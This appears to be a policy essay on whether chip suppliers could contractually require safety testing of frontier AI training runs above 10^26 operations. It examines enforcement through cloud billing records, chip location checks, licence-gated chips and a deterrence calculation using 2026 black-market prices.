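The conditions that Nvidia reportedly set in 2026 concern who rents its chips and where the chips are. A safety condition would have to concern what people compute on them, much as the lathe maker's clause concerns what people make on the lathe. Suppose a chip supplier adds a clause to all its sales that bars anyone from using the chips for a training run of more than 10^26 operations unless an outside tester evaluates the model for dangerous abilities and the developer sends a report to a named body. The clause also requires every buyer to include it in contracts with later buyers and tenants.

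A model cannot be tested before it is trained, so the tester would have to examine it at set points during the run and again at the end. The threshold comes from reporting rules that the US government introduced in 2023 and the Trump administration revoked in January 2025. A run at the threshold would take about 28 million chip-hours, assuming that one B300 does 10^15 useful operations a second in training, which is a round guess. Ten thousand B300s would need about 116 days, and renting them at late November's price of $7.19 an hour each would cost about $200 million.

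The argument that this clause would work has six premises:

1. The supplier wants it even if it costs sales.
2. The provider has no good substitute for the supplier's chips.
3. The clause binds whoever holds or rents the chips.
4. Someone can see a breach.
5. The penalty outweighs the gain.
6. The law lets the clause stand.

All six conditions have to be true of the same company at the same time, because a supplier gains very little from detecting a breach by someone it cannot penalise.

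### Would the supplier want it?

Nvidia, again under pressure from Washington, announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their chips are. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new compliance chief would also report to Nvidia's chief executive and board. Three days later, senators from both parties questioned the chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggled chips and sales to Megaspeed. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren asking how he had spent years raising profits "by putting America's national security at risk".

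A safety clause would bring Nvidia no income. If it reduced data-centre revenue by 1% from last year's $193.7 billion, it would cost the company about $1.9 billion a year. Because demand exceeds supply, that loss might not appear until demand weakened.

Chip companies want some control over how their chips are used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that controls built into chips could help companies enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who train AI on cheap gaming cards. But that control protects prices, and a supplier could build it without checking whether anyone had tested a model.

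A supplier's public doubts about what is technically possible are also weak evidence. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors a chip-tracking bill, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) includes both quotations and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

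Acting alone, then, a supplier would probably not adopt the clause. It might do so if a government required it, or threatened something worse.

### Could the provider buy elsewhere?

A neocloud would find it hard to leave Nvidia within a year or two, because its tenants' software runs on Nvidia's chips and its lenders expect those chips as collateral. But the clause targets the few developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and they have the best alternatives to Nvidia, such as the Google chips that Anthropic planned to buy. Google would supply the chips, provide the compute and use it as a tenant.

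The Chinese developers Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have also begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report cited in 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. They are reacting to a ban on the best American chips, and a testing requirement alone would give them less reason to switch. Still, the clause would constrain the largest developers only if Nvidia, AMD and Google all adopted it, and an agreement among them to do so would be a group boycott.

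### Whom would the clause bind?

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia's distributors usually sell to resellers rather than to the final customer. A use restriction in Nvidia's contract with a distributor would then bind the compute provider only if the distributor and the reseller each copied it into their own sales contracts, and the provider would have to copy it again to bind a tenant. There are only a few big distributors but many small resellers worldwide.

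Putting the clause in the driver licence would avoid this chain, but the supplier would probably have only an ordinary contract claim against a company it may never have heard of.

Avellar and Grunewald note that export law applies to later holders, but that Nvidia is responsible for a resale only if it knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. Nvidia therefore has little legal reason to track its chips after the first sale. A government would have to turn a safety clause into a rule for it to bind later owners as securely as section 744.24 does.

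### Knowing the customer and knowing the computation

Avellar and Grunewald distinguish checks on where the chips are, who buys or rents them, and what they are used for. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective, along with location checks that measure signal delay. Identity checks ("know your customer", or KYC) get a medium rating, and comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business gets a low one.

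A provider can detect a breach of a ban on Chinese military tenants by finding out who really owns the tenant. Identity checks would not reveal a breach of the safety clause by the company most likely to break it, a well-known AI developer that would pass every check even on the day it started a forbidden run.

Fleet Intelligence has the same limitation. It verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), but this does not show what a tenant is training. The system also still covers only a small share of chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) puts its coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, around 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

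### Clouds as intermediaries

Compute providers are the obvious source of information about workloads because they run the machines. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose giving them legal duties like those of banks, which must keep records of their customers and help stop illegal flows of money. Providers would have to secure AI systems against theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers say about that use and, in some cases, cut customers off.

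Heim and colleagues find that providers can do much of this with information they already hold. To bill a customer, a provider has to know how many chips the customer used and for how long. With basic technical data on how the hardware ran, it can probably also tell whether a job was training a model or running a finished one. It cannot tell whether the customer carried out a particular safety evaluation without looking at the customer's code and data.

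This may be enough for the clause. The provider could add up a tenant's chip-hours and, as the total approached 28 million, ask the named body whether a report had arrived. It would never need to see the model, because the outside tester would judge the tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar proposal, with warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of a regulatory threshold. The paper rates 20 such mechanisms for readiness and classes billing records as usable now.

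Telling training from other work is harder. Ansari reports that automatic classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Suppose that a classifier judges every kind of job correctly 95% of the time, and that 20 out of 1,000 large rentals are training runs above the threshold. It would flag 19 of those runs and 49 of the other 980 rentals, so nearly three-quarters of the rentals flagged for investigation would be false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

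Splitting a run is a simpler way around the limit. A developer could train for 39 days with one provider, save the unfinished model, and continue with a second provider and then a third. Each would record a little over nine million chip-hours. This takes no new technique, because developers already save copies of a model throughout training. Only someone with all three providers' records could add up the total. Nvidia could do some of this with the customer lists it reportedly collects, but it would then hold the training plans of companies that compete with those it has invested in, so an outside body would be a better choice.

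Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much capacity each provider has given each customer. They rate the audits' effectiveness as medium and note that nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. Such audits would suit both the clause and section 744.24, which depends on the same kind of total.

None of this helps with a company that trains on its own chips. Heim and colleagues want providers' duties to cover internal use as well, so that a developer with its own data centres cannot avoid them. That relies on the company reporting itself or on someone finding the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would complete the run in about 290 days. A developer willing to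 wait that long could therefore exceed the clause's limit in a facility close to the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

Sales records help fill that gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, leaving about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are the most advanced of the technical methods. Each modern AI chip contains a secret key that identifies it. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in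 Singapore, while one just across the border in Malaysia could answer much faster.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that verifying a chip's location by timing its replies to servers would cost under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia plans to introduce its own on its Blackwell chips, which include the B300. An owner can still undermine the method by slowing down replies to make the chip's position less certain, using fast private lines to make the chip seem closer than it is, or taking over one of the timing servers. The method also cannot locate a chip while it is in a crate, which is when smugglers usually move it.

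In a cruder check that needs no firmware, an inspector picks a chip by serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips had gone to Shenzhen would struggle to meet that deadline. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as highly effective, though embassy staff would need training to recognise fakes.

The Chip Security Act, which Foster supports, would require a check of this kind for exported AI chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, and that autumn Congress was considering including it in the annual defence bill. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out two weaknesses in the text. The Commerce Department may choose periodic audits, which need not be unannounced, instead of location checks. The department also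 has a year to impose the requirement.

Even a perfect location check would do little to enforce the safety clause directly, because a forbidden run could take place where the chips are supposed to be. It would help indirectly by showing the supplier which chips had left the companies that agreed to the clause.

### Chips that stop without a licence

A supplier with a stronger technical control would not need to find the person who breached the clause. O'Gara and colleagues describe one such control, offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The licence is a short file, signed by the supplier, that names the chip and gives it an allowance, such as a number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and stops when the allowance runs out. The owner then has to ask the supplier for another file.

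This resembles Mazak's relocation lock, except that the owner needs a new code at regular intervals even if nothing has moved. It would bind a second-hand buyer who had made no promises. With monthly licences, a 116-day run would need at least three renewals after the first licence, and a supplier that learned of a missing report could refuse the next renewal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the related point that being able to switch off diverted chips would discourage people from diverting them.

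The allowance alone would not enforce the clause, because a chip's count of its own operations does not show whether it is one of 10,000 working on the same model. The supplier would also need a trustworthy record of which chips were connected, which O'Gara and colleagues treat as a separate mechanism with its own research problems.

No working product existed in 2026. Ansari cites one design that adds thousands of small security blocks to a chip and takes up less than 1% of an H100, but says on-chip metering still needs research and development. The paper relays an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to build, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Changing the software on existing chips might not avoid this delay.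 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably not secure enough, so new chips could be necessary.

### Objections to control through chips

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that hardware controls are unsuitable for governing domestic frontier developers. Ball's most serious objection is that on-chip controls that inspect computations would be a government-mandated security hole in every advanced chip, and at worst a way to watch all AI computing. As a precedent, Ball cites the Chinese infiltration of American telephone networks, which exploited, at least in part, the access that the law required for police wiretaps.

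The privacy objection is strong against chips that monitor the computations they run. A licence that only counts operations reveals much less about the user, but it has security risks. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep forbidden chips running, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down a hospital's servers as well as a rogue developer's. The objection is weak against billing records, which providers keep whether or not a safety clause exists.

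Ball also expects controls to push AI work into an underground market and encourage rival countries to build their own chips. Export controls provide evidence for both, including the grey market in Shenzhen. But those export controls are a ban, and a developer that can buy chips legally by submitting to tests has less reason to pay a smuggler or wait years for a new chip industry.

A fixed threshold also weakens as algorithms improve. Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year. If that means developers need only a quarter as much computing each year for the same ability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 two years later, far below the clause's limit. Thresholds written before reasoning models appeared also missed those models, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training. A supplier could lower the limit in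 new contracts, but existing contracts would keep the old one.

Ball proposes that private bodies certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over what their users do, which gives them a reason to come forward that the supplier's clause does not. The two could work together. If a certificate counted as the report, providers would have to check only for developers without one.

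### When breach pays

A company that cares only about money will break the clause when

G > p × (D + S)

where G is its gain, p is the chance that someone detects the breach and acts on it, D is the damages it would pay, and S is the value of the future supply it would lose.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer that wants to skip the tests offers a neocloud $200 million to rent 10,000 B300s for 116 days. The neocloud could rent the same chips to others for $150 million, so breach gains it $50 million. If caught, it would owe $20 million in damages and lose $480 million in profit because it couldn't get Nvidia's next generation of chips. Breach is profitable if the chance of detection is below 10%, since 0.1 × ($20 million + $480 million) = $50 million.

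Almost all of the deterrence comes from the threat of losing supply. With damages alone, the neocloud would gain from a breach even if it were certain to be caught. If AMD could replace three-quarters of the lost business, S would fall to $120 million, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 36% to deter a breach. A neocloud close to insolvency has no future supply to lose, much as Technopromexport had little left to lose by the time Siemens sued it.

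A neocloud's gain from breaking the clause also depends on the rental market. When chips are scarce, it can replace the developer at once and gains almost nothing by breaking the clause. A provider with empty racks is much more likely to accept a tenant without asking questions. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centres in Asia were trying to rent spare capacity to American buyers after the November rule.

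Black-market prices give some idea of how much a provider can gain by selling its chips to someone the rules exclude. In June 2026 an eight-GPU B300 server cost about $1.1 million in China and $400,000 in the United States, according to 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026). *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million by late November, five to six times the American price. In early December 方 reported a price of $3 million.

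If a server sells for $3 million in China and $600,000 at home, the gain from selling it in China is $2.4 million, compared with $700,000 in June. The gain more than tripled in under six months as enforcement tightened, so a penalty that was just large enough in June would have been far too small by December. Brokers and smugglers take part of the difference, and the original owner may receive much less of it.

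Damages equal to the server's $600,000 price would not deter the sale even if detection were certain. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the total penalty would have to be $9.6 million a server, or 16 times its price, and a court would probably strike out agreed damages of that size. If damages were $600,000, losing future supply would have to cost the owner the other $9 million. An owner that sold 50 servers would have to lose $450 million in future profits. A large provider might have that much at stake, but few small ones would.

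These prices overstate the temptation to break a safety clause because they come from buyers who cannot get the chips legally at all. A developer subject to the clause can have the chips if it accepts the tests. If testing left all 10,000 chips idle for two weeks, it would cost about $24 million at $7.19 per chip-hour. That is roughly $19,000 for each of the 1,250 servers, or less than 1% of the black-market gain. A developer racing a rival would pay a provider more than that to skip the tests, and one that expected its model to fail would pay far more, because for it the clause would amount to a ban.

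The clause would therefore deter best if the tests were quick and the supplier could credibly threaten to refuse the next order. Withdrawing service would add little deterrence. 快科技 reports that Nvidia says it gives no support to diverted machines, yet buyers were paying almost three times as much for them by December. Chips also fail less often than was assumed earlier for servers cut off from their supplier. Avellar and Grunewald note that staff at Delta, the academic supercomputer, replaced only about 0.45% of its GPUs a year, compared with the assumed 5% and 10%.

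### Would the law let it stand?

As with a ban on untested tenants, a supplier acting alone could probably impose the clause in the United States but would find it harder in Europe. The supplier would be safest if a government order backed the clause.

Even where the clause is legal, existing customer contracts could delay its enforcement. Many of CoreWeave's long contracts, for example, will run until around 2030. A provider that accepted the clause in 2027 could not simply impose it on a tenant whose contract did not mention it, and if it cut the tenant off anyway, the tenant could sue. The supplier would have to exempt existing contracts or wait for them to end. Some providers' terms let them change their general policies during a contract, which may allow them to apply the clause to smaller tenants sooner.

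### Four cases

The clause affects companies very differently. The table assumes the same hypothetical $50 million gain from breach for each company and shows how likely detection would have to be to make breach unprofitable.

| Who breaks the clause | Does the clause bind it? | Damages plus lost supply or access | Chance of detection needed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer, a neocloud | Yes, by its own contract | $20m + $480m | 10% | Complies while it wants more chips |
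| Buyer of used chips | Only if it signed or accepted a licence | $0 + $10m | Over 100% | Ignores the clause |
| Tenant, an AI developer | Yes, if the provider passed it on | $20m + $80m | 50% | Complies if providers share records |
| Foreign buyer backed by its state | On paper | $0 + $20m | Over 100% | Ignores the clause |

The first buyer is the easiest to control because it signed the contract, the supplier knows its address, and it will probably want the next generation of chips. To deter it from breaking the terms, the supplier needs only a one-in-ten chance of catching a violation. Provider audits might achieve that if the neocloud feared that a tenant or an employee would report it.

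A buyer of used chips may have bought them honestly from a neocloud that was selling off its assets. The buyer has no contract with the supplier and would lose only some support for breaking the terms, so even the certainty of being caught would not deter it. This matters more when chips change hands faster, as they did after the November rule. Stan reports that a Shenzhen vendor said Russians and Iranians also bought Nvidia chips from him. The remedies are a government rule that follows the chip, like section 744.24, or a chip that needs a licence to run.

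The $80 million represents the tenant's cost of losing its capacity in the middle of a run and finding more. A developer with several providers would lose less, and a careful one could split its run among them to stay below each provider's alarm threshold, which would make detection unlikely. If providers pooled their chip-hour totals, the chance of detecting a 28-million-hour job on rented chips might well exceed one half, because few customers rent on that scale.

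The foreign buyer in the table can turn to a domestic chip industry, and its courts will not enforce the supplier's claim. Its government may also forbid it to send the report. This state backing matters less than the alternative supply of chips. If the same buyer had no other source of advanced chips and stood to lose $480 million without them, breach would become unprofitable once the chance of detection passed about 10%, even if no court ever awarded damages. That threshold is almost the same as the neocloud's. India could keep CIRUS running because it had learned to make the fuel itself, and a state that cannot yet make its own chips has more reason to keep its promise.
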